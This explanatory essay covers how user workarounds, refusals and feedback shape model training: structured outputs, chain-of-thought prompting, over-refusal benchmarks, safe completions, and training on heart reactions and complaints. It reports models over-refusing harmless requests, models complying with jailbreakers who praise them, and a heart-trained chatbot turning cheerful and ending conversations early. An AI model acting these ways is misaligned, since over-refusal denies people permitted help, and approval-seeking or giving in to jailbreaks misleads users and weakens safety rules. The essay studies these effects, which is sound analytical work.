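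Structured Outputs, which OpenAI released in August 2024, combined two remedies. OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas, and it added constrained decoding, which limits which tokens the model can choose. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model writes in, and normally it can pick any token next. OpenAI's software turns the schema into a grammar, works out after each token which tokens the grammar allows next, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, the model can write an opening brace at the start of an answer but not halfway through a label.

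| Model | Score on OpenAI's test of complex schemas |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | under 40% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version, after schema training | 93% |
| The same GPT-4o with constrained decoding | 100% |

Constrained decoding accounts for the last seven points. Training accounts for some of the rest of the gap, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much, because the two models differ in many other ways and OpenAI gives no score for the newer one without its schema training.

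A 7% failure rate compounds over repeated requests. A program might make ten requests in a row and need every answer to fit. If each request succeeds 93% of the time, independently of the rest, all ten succeed only 48% of the time. OpenAI concluded that 93% was still not reliable enough for developers to build on.

Constrained decoding could also have guaranteed the layout without any new training. OpenAI made it available for some uses on older models, including the GPT-4 that had scored under 40%. But it guarantees only the layout, and OpenAI warns that the values can still be wrong. A model that misunderstands the booking schema could put the departure date in the arrival field, and the grammar would accept it. Training is probably most useful for getting the values right, which a grammar cannot enforce.

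The developers were lead users in von Hippel's full sense, because they found the defect and invented much of the fix. Willison points out that outside tools such as jsonformer could already guarantee valid output from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's customers could not do the same with its models, because OpenAI's servers choose the tokens. OpenAI credits jsonformer and four other open-source projects as inspiration.

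This case is about as well documented as any of its kind. In its launch announcement, OpenAI describes the workaround, says that its product replaces it, and thanks the people whose ideas it borrowed. The announcement is advertising, but OpenAI had little to gain by falsely crediting outsiders. It does not say that developers' retries became training data. Most likely its staff noticed the problem and wrote a training goal, the staff route described earlier. They did not need to reward the model for pleasing developers, because a program can check whether an answer fits a schema. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, says that they no longer need to retry badly formatted answers or write strongly worded prompts.

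### "Let's think step by step"

The most famous workaround came at least partly from players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, wrote the story. Players and early OpenAI customers found that GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic when they asked for the answer outright, but could often solve a problem if they wrote a scene in which a character worked through it aloud. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* dates the discovery to July 2020.

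*You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early write-up by one such player, describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between two copies of the game. One copy picked out the first number and the other kept the running total. The player almost gave up several times. One reader remarked that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be those that hid how much work the human was doing. Another tried similar tricks and got much worse results.

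Gwern uses a simple calculation to explain why writing out the steps helps. If a problem has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability P, it gets the whole problem right with probability Pⁿ. With five steps, a 90% success rate per step gives 59% overall, while 99% gives 95%. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, so P rises and the overall rate rises much faster. The written steps also serve as working memory, because the model can read them back. Gwern speculates that GPT-3 didn't do this unprompted because people seldom show their working in the text it learned to imitate.

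Researchers then began to study the trick. Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) proposed the phrase "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" but did not measure its effect. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, supplied the measurements. They added a sentence at the start of the model's answer, let it write out its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the wording mattered a great deal:

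| Words added | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| None | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

Adding arbitrary words did nothing, while every phrase that encouraged reasoning helped. "Act like an expert" prompts fail this kind of check. On GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems, "Let's think step by step" raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%. The phrase did not help small models, nor did it help on everyday common-sense questions. Sometimes the model reached the right answer, then continued reasoning and changed to a wrong one.

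*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that automatically searched for a better wording than the best-known phrase and found one. The new, longer version asks the model to work step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". With it, the model scored 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K. People who improvise workarounds are good at finding what is wrong with a model, but developers shouldn't assume that those workarounds are the best fixes.

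Developers later trained models to write out their reasoning without a special prompt. In *The CoT Collection* (2023), Kim, Joo and colleagues did this for small models, which had gained little from prompting, by fine-tuning two versions of Google's Flan-T5 on worked solutions. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", researchers' term for written-out reasoning.) Average accuracy on a set of hard tasks the models had not practised rose by 4.3 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.6 for the larger. According to Gwern, training on such material was standard by 2023 and had brought large gains. Models trained specifically to reason appeared in 2024, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026.

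The record only partly supports a direct link between hobbyists' prompting experiments and the later training of models to reason. Kim and colleagues set out to train small models to do what large ones could do by prompting, so in their case the prompting trick clearly led to the training. Some evidence also suggests that researchers knew about the hobbyists. Reynolds and McDonell list informal GPT-3 experiments among their references, and Kojima and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell's phrase as similar to their own.

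None of this shows that the big laboratories trained reasoning models because of what players did. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) traces the idea to academic work on arithmetic, including a 2017 paper on generating worked solutions in ordinary language, three years before the players' discovery. Gwern, who gives the players most credit, says that academic groups "rediscovered" the method several times. If so, researchers could evidently find it without the players' help. Anyone who wanted a model to do arithmetic would probably have tried showing it worked examples eventually.

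The players' main contribution may have been to show that GPT-3 already had an ability that plain questions failed to reveal. A developer needs to train a model that can do arithmetic when coaxed to use that ability by default, rather than teach it arithmetic from scratch.

The phrase has since outlived its purpose as a workaround. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that many recent models reason in steps without being asked, and that asking them to do so had little effect. They also found that models built to reason gained marginally at best from the request and took 20–80% longer. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that the old prompt may interfere with how such models tend to set out their reasoning.

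Training may also have made models deliberate more than they need to. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested a prompt that makes a reasoning model skip its long deliberation. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it was about as likely, or more likely, to get at least one right, and it wrote far less. Usage data from the same period would still contain many requests to think step by step, typed by people who learned the phrase in 2022. A company that only counted those requests would conclude that its models needed to deliberate more.

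### Latent demand at Anthropic

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, watches for improvised uses of products, a principle he calls latent demand. In an interview on Lenny's Podcast, transcribed by Versolexis, he says that when people "misuse" a product for something its makers never planned, they show how it should develop next. His example is Facebook Marketplace, which began with the observation that 40% of posts in Facebook groups were about buying and selling.

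Claude Code's plan mode began the same way. Users kept telling Claude to think a task through but not to write any code yet. Cherny noticed the pattern one Sunday night while reading public bug reports and an internal feedback channel. He says on the Light Cone podcast, also transcribed by Versolexis, that he built the feature in about half an hour and users had it on Monday morning. Plan mode adds one sentence to the prompt, asking Claude not to code. He now starts about 80% of his own sessions in this mode.

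Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, came from people using the original tool to monitor tomato plants, analyse a genome and recover wedding photos from a broken hard drive. At the time, Claude Code ran in a text window meant for programmers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, reports that the team built Cowork in about a week and a half and launched it in January 2026. Cowork runs the same agent with an easier-to-use interface and added protection against deleting files by accident.

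This account of what led to the products comes from the person who made the decisions. It is plausible, though people who build successful products tend to remember a clear reason for them. But neither product required Anthropic to train Claude differently. The model could already do what the man with the tomatoes wanted. He needed the patience to install it, and post-training would not have changed that.

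### When to train and when to add a button

Plan mode is a less clear case. Claude could plan well when told to, so a button was enough to save people some typing. Knowing when a plan is needed is harder. Moving a company's customer records to a new database calls for one, but correcting a spelling mistake doesn't. A fixed sentence in the prompt cannot make that distinction, but a model might learn to. Cherny said in the same interview that Claude Code could now enter plan mode by itself, and that his team wanted it to do so when a person would have. He did not say whether they were using training to achieve this.

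Old sessions in which users typed "don't code yet" would look like ideal training examples, but they would need careful handling because many of those users were protecting themselves against a weaker model. Cherny recalls that six months earlier he had to watch Claude even after they had agreed on a plan, whereas the newer version almost always stuck to it. Training on the old requests could teach a capable model to be as cautious as its predecessor needed to be. Some people also ask for a plan, sometimes in exactly the same words, because they are still working out what they want, and a more capable model doesn't remove that need.

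Cherny is wary of building too much around a model's current weaknesses. In his experience, such additions improve performance by perhaps 10–20% until the next model erases the gain. He doesn't expect plan mode to last either. He often advises waiting, since the improvement will come "for free". But someone outside the product team still has to decide what to train the next model to do, and a well-tested list of what users keep having to do for the current one seems a sensible place to start.

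Complaints about style need different treatment, because users often want different things. When Cherny's team shortened Claude Code's display so that it no longer listed every file the model read, some users objected on GitHub. The team added a setting that restored the details, and kept adjusting it when people were still unhappy. OpenAI faced a similar complaint about ChatGPT's frequent em dashes, which many users had tried and failed to prevent with instructions. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now follow a standing instruction to avoid them. He did not say whether training had made the difference, but instruction-following was the right thing to fix. A developer can safely train every model to avoid broken JSON because nobody wants it, but plenty of people like em dashes, and they would have needed a workaround if the model had been trained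 never to use them.

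## Workarounds to refusals

When someone rewords a refused request, the log shows a refusal, another attempt and sometimes an answer. People with very different aims produce the same record. A programmer asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a frozen program, and the model refuses because of the word "kill". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this example to explain over-refusal, or declining a request that the developer's own rules allow. A woman who asks how thieves get into locked cars might be worried about her own car, writing a crime novel or planning a theft, and the rules allow a general answer. A man asks for help getting into his former girlfriend's email account, and the rules forbid giving it.

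The developer wants the programmer to get an answer at once, the woman to get a general answer, and the man to get no help however often he asks. All three may try again after a refusal, and the log records their words but not their reasons. Asking for reasons doesn't fully solve this, because people can lie and because models sometimes refuse more often when users explain themselves truthfully. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a study of small models for criminal-law work, found that invoking legal authority could increase refusals, and it cites a similar result for stated authorisation in cybersecurity. A defence lawyer who honestly explains her job might therefore need more attempts than someone who explains nothing, and look more suspicious in the log.

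Refusals probably cause only a small share of workarounds. In the public conversations that Liu and colleagues studied, refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in one collection and under 1% in the other. They were about as common before praise as before complaints, and people mostly complained about bad answers. But the complaint data don't include people who gave up after a refusal.

### Loosen or resist

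A developer can draw opposite lessons from the same log. If many people reword the same refused request, perhaps the refusal is a mistake and the developer should loosen the rule. Or perhaps the model gives in too easily, and the developer should train it to refuse the reworded versions too. Automatic training can push the model in either direction without anyone deciding which is right. Rewarding whatever answer finally satisfied the user trains the model to give in, especially since users tend to praise answers that the model should have refused to give. Treating every second attempt as an attack trains it to refuse more firmly, even when a programmer has a legitimate request.

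Counting the people who try again does not settle the matter either. Suppose 1,000 people rephrase a refused request, of whom 950 are harmless and 50 are not. Serving a harmless person is worth 1, and each harmful success costs c. If loosening the rule gives all of them what they asked for, it gains 950 and loses 50c, so it pays only while

950 > 50c, or c < 19

The value of c may well be below 19 if the 50 want an insulting poem about a colleague, but it is far above 19 if they want to poison someone. In the poisoning case, loosening the rule is a mistake even though 95% of the people it frustrates mean no harm. Even with 999 harmless people and one harmful one, the break-even value of c is only 999. A developer might therefore reasonably refuse a question about a weapon that could kill thousands, even if almost everyone who asks it is a student.

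Usage telemetry supplies neither c nor the split between 950 and 50, so someone has to estimate both.

Effort is also harder to interpret when people are working around refusals, because someone who keeps trying may be determined to do harm, whereas a shop owner who keeps trying to get correct sums out of a chatbot shows how much she needs them. Suppose half of the harmless people give up after each further refusal, but only a tenth of the harmful ones do. After three more refusals, about 119 harmless people and 36 harmful ones are still trying, and the break-even point has fallen from 19 to about 3.3. These drop-out rates are invented, and harmless people could turn out to be more persistent, as a nurse with a patient waiting might be. A company would need to find out the real rates before treating persistence as a sign of legitimate need.

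### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many it declines. XSTest, a widely used test, has 250 handwritten safe prompts and a set of unsafe prompts with similar structure. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are harmless. Some refusals are worse than others, so *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades responses from 1, a direct answer, to 5, where the model scolds the user, refuses even safe related requests or ends the conversation.

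The over-refusal rate means little on its own, because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore also measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer. They tested 21 open-weight models, and on OR-Bench the results varied enormously:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
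|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how it handled harmful ones (r = −0.032). Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still helped with more than one in ten harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. Many of the mistaken refusals seem to be reactions to particular words. Llama-3-8B declined to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. People who hit refusals like that one have found a defect, but loosening the model's rules would be the wrong fix because the rules never forbade the conversation. The model needs to get better at telling harmless requests from harmful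 ones.

The low correlation comes from comparing models that differ in how well they draw the distinction, so it does not mean that a developer can make a particular model more permissive without also making it give more harmful help. The automatic judges also agreed much more about what counted as a refusal than about what counted as harmful help, so the second column is less certain than the first.

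Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September, lets readers compare the same model in two settings. Anthropic tested each model without added instructions through its API, the connection software developers use, and then on claude.ai, its consumer website, where hidden instructions include advice on safety.

| Claude model | Harmless requests refused: API | claude.ai | Harmful requests given some help: API | claude.ai |
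|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |

With the website's instructions, Fable 5.1 helped with harmful requests less than a tenth as often as without them, but refused about one harmless request in 300. Anthropic made this trade-off without any retraining. By these figures, over-refusal has almost disappeared from the newest Claude models, even on sensitive subjects.

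Anthropic tested Fable 5 without the classifiers it uses in the finished product, which are smaller models that watch for dangerous requests and answers, so users had a different experience when the model came out in June 2026. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of its tasks went to a weaker model instead. If a company had seen users rewording those questions and retrained the main model to be more willing to answer, it would not have fixed the problem, because the classifiers were causing the refusals.

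*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users but thought misuse could be catastrophic, meaning that c was enormous. Over the next several weeks, it consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about their lab results, but the classifier still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

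Users' complaints may have hastened the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major source of criticism from developers. It also quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. But Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and working to improve, so it might have loosened the classifier anyway.

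Anthropic has also moved toward stricter safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests to Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Companies can build safety data from real attempts to misuse their models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic retains user data partly to catch new attacks and reduce false alarms, but promises not to train new Claude models on it.

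### Safe completions

Neither lesson quite fits the woman asking about car thieves. Refusing would fail a probably harmless person, but answering in full might help a thief. For years OpenAI trained its models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes giving o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, two versions of a technical question about setting off a fireworks material from a distance. Both versions asked for the same information, but o3 answered one in full and flatly refused the other. Such behavior gives users a reason to reword refused requests, since a small change can get them a full answer.

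In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a different method with GPT-5, which it calls safe completions. The model learns to consider what its answer would make possible and to help as far as the rules allow. First it imitates examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies the scores:

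reward = h × s

A reply can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering something else of use. OpenAI multiplies the helpfulness score by a safety score to get the reward. With invented scores for the question about car thieves, step-by-step instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An overview of well-known methods, with advice on protecting a car, might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, the highest of the three. If OpenAI added the scores instead, a very helpful answer could make up for being unsafe. Multiplying them prevents this for a definite violation, which scores 0 for safety, but not for a mild one. A reply that strays slightly over the line, with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, would get 0.63, slightly more than the safe overview.

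OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. The old policy required the model to refuse requests that sought, or too closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing. The new one is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. General information about crime became acceptable, but the model should still refuse someone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested would otherwise be harmless.

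To isolate the effect of the training, Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a test model that differed only in the method of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, although those two models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged the replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
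|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The new method made the test model much more helpful without making it less safe overall. Automatic grading of about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts gave broadly similar results, except that the test model did slightly worse on safety when users showed clear malicious intent on illicit topics. Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were mostly minor. Unsafe answers tended to be less serious under the new method. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

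A partial answer also changes the calculation for the 1,000 people who try again. Suppose it gives the harmless users 80% of what they wanted and the harmful users 10%. The developer gains 760 and loses 5c, so a partial answer is worth giving while c is below 152, compared with 19 for a full answer. How much a partial answer helps depends on the subject. A novelist can do without the exact steps of a burglary, but a toxicologist may need the very detail that was left out.

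Partial answers can also reveal too much when a model looks for something useful to add. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on harmful requests through the API, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic found that the model would refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details while trying to reduce the danger. Many of these replies discouraged drug use, and the grading was deliberately strict.

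Users supplied the prompts for OpenAI's tests, but their reactions did not determine the reward. Someone who wanted the full instructions may well be annoyed by an overview and try again. If OpenAI had trained the model to avoid such retries, it would have discouraged the behaviour it was trying to teach.

### Replika and erotic role-play

When adults ask a chatbot for erotic role-play, they usually make their purpose clear. A model that declines may be following its company's rules correctly, and the dispute is over whether the company should have those rules.

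Replika, an app that gives each user a chatbot companion, faced this dispute in February 2023 when it removed erotic role-play. Tong (2023) reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that the app had 2 million users. The 250,000 who paid could make the chatbot their romantic partner for $69.99 a year. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, said that customers had learned to reach unfiltered conversations the app wasn't built for, which would mean the erotic use began as a workaround.

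By 2023, the company had helped create the demand for sexual content. According to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, it had earlier decided to allow romantic conversations because of feedback that they eased loneliness and sadness. Artem Rodichev, its former head of AI, told Tong that Replika embraced sexual content after seeing that it could bring in subscriptions. Kuyda denied that the company had lured users with promises of sex, but said it had briefly run advertisements for "NSFW" pictures.

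Italy's data protection authority banned Replika around the time of the removal, citing reports that minors and emotionally fragile people could reach sexual content. Kuyda said the decision was unrelated to the ban and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. Users were distraught. Some considered themselves married to their chatbots, and one told Tong that the company had "basically lobotomized" his.

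In March, Replika partly relented. Tong reported in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* that anyone who had joined before 1 February 2023 could switch back to the earlier version. Newer customers could not, and the company planned a separate app for romantic relationships. Kuyda wrote that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" and that the only remedy was to give people their partners back as they had been.

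She was offering to repair a loss, which is a narrower reason than meeting demand. A new user might have wanted erotic role-play just as much, but had no existing relationship for the company to take away. The cut-off date also helped Replika's business, because it appeased the subscribers most likely to leave and didn't commit the company to sexual content for everyone else.

Motherboard reported that Replika had changed its filters and then let users with older accounts return to the previous version. Neither decision seems to have involved training a model on users' complaints. Because the previous version still existed, the company could reverse its policy by switching users back to it.

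### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to verified adults, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, he replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). His position is close to the liberal argument for trusting users' choices.

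There was clearly some demand for sexual or romantic chat. In 2023, the company behind the chatbot Kuki told Tong that such messages made up a quarter of the more than one billion Kuki had received, even though the company had designed it to deflect them.

OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December 2025, postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, and put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When trained on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Altman could announce the new policy in a post on X, but the old limit was part of the model's training,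 and removing it also removed limits the company wanted to keep.

The age check was another obstacle. OpenAI relied on software that guesses a user's age from behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the software misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and that ChatGPT had 100 million under-age users a week. At that rate, about 12 million minors could have passed as adults. OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed Adult Mode, warning that sexual conversations could foster unhealthy emotional attachment.

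Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a small return. The risk was real. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) notes that Elon Musk's xAI had drawn worldwide condemnation the year before, after people used its chatbot Grok to make fake sexual images of real people. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but this is hard to judge from outside because much of the account rests on unnamed sources. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

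In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that ChatGPT's adult content option had no launch date yet and that the existing restrictions on erotic content still applied.

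## Ratings, reactions and kept work as training signals

In ordinary use, people tend to be satisfied when they leave a heart reaction, accept a suggestion or keep the code a model wrote. But once a company rewards these signals, training pushes the model towards anything that increases them, whether or not users are better off.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their reward partly because people who gave them tended to come back. Among new users, those whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already enjoyed the chatbot might both send hearts and return.

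The team trained a reward model on a million replies from real conversations. Each came with up to ten turns of earlier conversation and a label, 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about 1,000 in a million ordinary replies get a heart, so the team added more replies with hearts until they made up 10% of the examples. A 0 means only that the user didn't tap the heart, whether the reply helped or annoyed them.

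The reward model predicted hearts well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten candidate chatbots on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with the change in hearts when real users tried each candidate, and found a correlation of 0.95. They suggest using the score to block the release of any model predicted to earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But Meta had not trained any of the ten models directly to earn hearts. Warmth may be a fair sign of a good reply in such models, but it may stop being one once training rewards warmth itself.

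The team then trained three versions of a language model from Meta's Llama family. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' judgements. Predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
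|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The base rate of 0.1% is 1,000 hearts per million prompts, so a 28% rise adds only about 280 (95% confidence interval 187 to 374). The smaller weight added 97, with an interval from 7 to 187, so its true effect could be close to zero. Even with the larger weight, more than 998,000 replies per million got no heart, and the test can't show whether the people who read them were any happier.

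Helpfulness fell by about 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary, but the formula that converts score gaps into preferences gives a rough idea of the loss. Taken at face value, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but it is an average over all the test prompts, whereas the extra hearts went to roughly one reply in 3,600.

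The replies changed mostly in tone. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the team considered it useful only for tone and style.

The training also taught the model to say goodbye. People often send a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. The version trained with the most weight on hearts answered gibberish with one farewell after another. The reward model gave a high score to a reply that answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

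Training on approval here led the model to try to end conversations early, even as approval rose. Critics often worry about the opposite effect, that such training will make chatbots try to prolong conversations. A user who has finished loses nothing when the model tries to end the conversation, but one who has just said that her day is going badly might have wanted to be asked about it.

The farewells probably explain little of the gain in hearts. With the largest weight, about 21,000 more replies per million contained "bye". If those replies received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts per million. Warmer language presumably accounts for most of the rest. A team that filtered out the goodbyes would have removed the most embarrassing symptom but left nearly all of the training pressure to earn hearts in place.

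Han and colleagues did better by trying several weights, and they judged 0.1 a healthy balance. They also propose counting the heart score only when a reply is already helpful, but in their experiment they added the scores, so a high enough heart score could make up for a less helpful reply. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point at both weights, even with the separate safety reward to counter the heart model's bias against refusals.

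### Praise and complaints

What users write in reply is a much richer source than hearts. Of the two public collections that Liu and colleagues studied, LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people try out and compare models, and WildChat from a free service that gave people access to GPT models in exchange for their conversations. The table shows how many of the user messages they labelled contained feedback on the previous answer:

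| Position of the user's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Many people stop after one good answer, so conversations that went wrong are overrepresented among long ones. These figures therefore don't mean that nearly every user is dissatisfied.

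A company would need software to find this feedback, and Liu and colleagues had trouble building it. When they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label messages, it found only 36% of those that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained some. Newer models are probably better at this, but a company that knows a message is praise still has to decide what a model should learn from it.

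In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, and they often set the model a clear and difficult task. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, they were the worst written on average, and many came from people trying to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its own safety rules. These users praised the model when it complied so that it would go further. A company that rewards every "great answer" therefore strengthens both good work on hard problems and compliance with jailbreaks. The second effect may be worse, because people manipulating a model have a reason to be generous with praise.

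Liu and colleagues then compared several ways of training on the conversations. One method makes praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely. In the others, GPT-4o-mini writes new answers for a weaker model to imitate, sometimes after seeing the user's complaint. The team tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by researchers, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. A higher score is better on both.

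| Training on WildChat | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised answers up, criticised answers down | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

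The row for random requests is the important comparison because it uses no feedback. Much of the improvement came from imitating a better model. Compared with that row, using the complaints raised scores somewhat on MT-Bench and lowered them a good deal on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a complaint often reveals a wish that the user left out of the request, so training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. Guessing may help with a vague question but hurt when the user has already said exactly what they want.

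A complaint is more useful when it says what is wrong and how to fix it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a small model repair deliberately damaged answers. It succeeded 49% of the time without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. A thumbs-down tells the model, at best, that something is wrong. However, this test involved revising single answers with the complaint available, and a lasting change to a model's behaviour is harder to get right.

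Some researchers look for reactions that users never put into words. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read chatbots' answers, and tracked their gaze by webcam. A reward model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred rose from 55% to 64% when this data was added. Guessing would score 50%, so the gain is useful, but it is small given how intrusive eye tracking is.

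### Learning from the next message

Several groups in 2026 tried to keep more of what a complaint says than a single score can hold. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model's own ability to understand a complaint. They show the model the original request together with the user's next message, and calculate how likely it would now be to write each token of its old answer. The training signal for a token is

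log (probability with the user's next message / probability without it)

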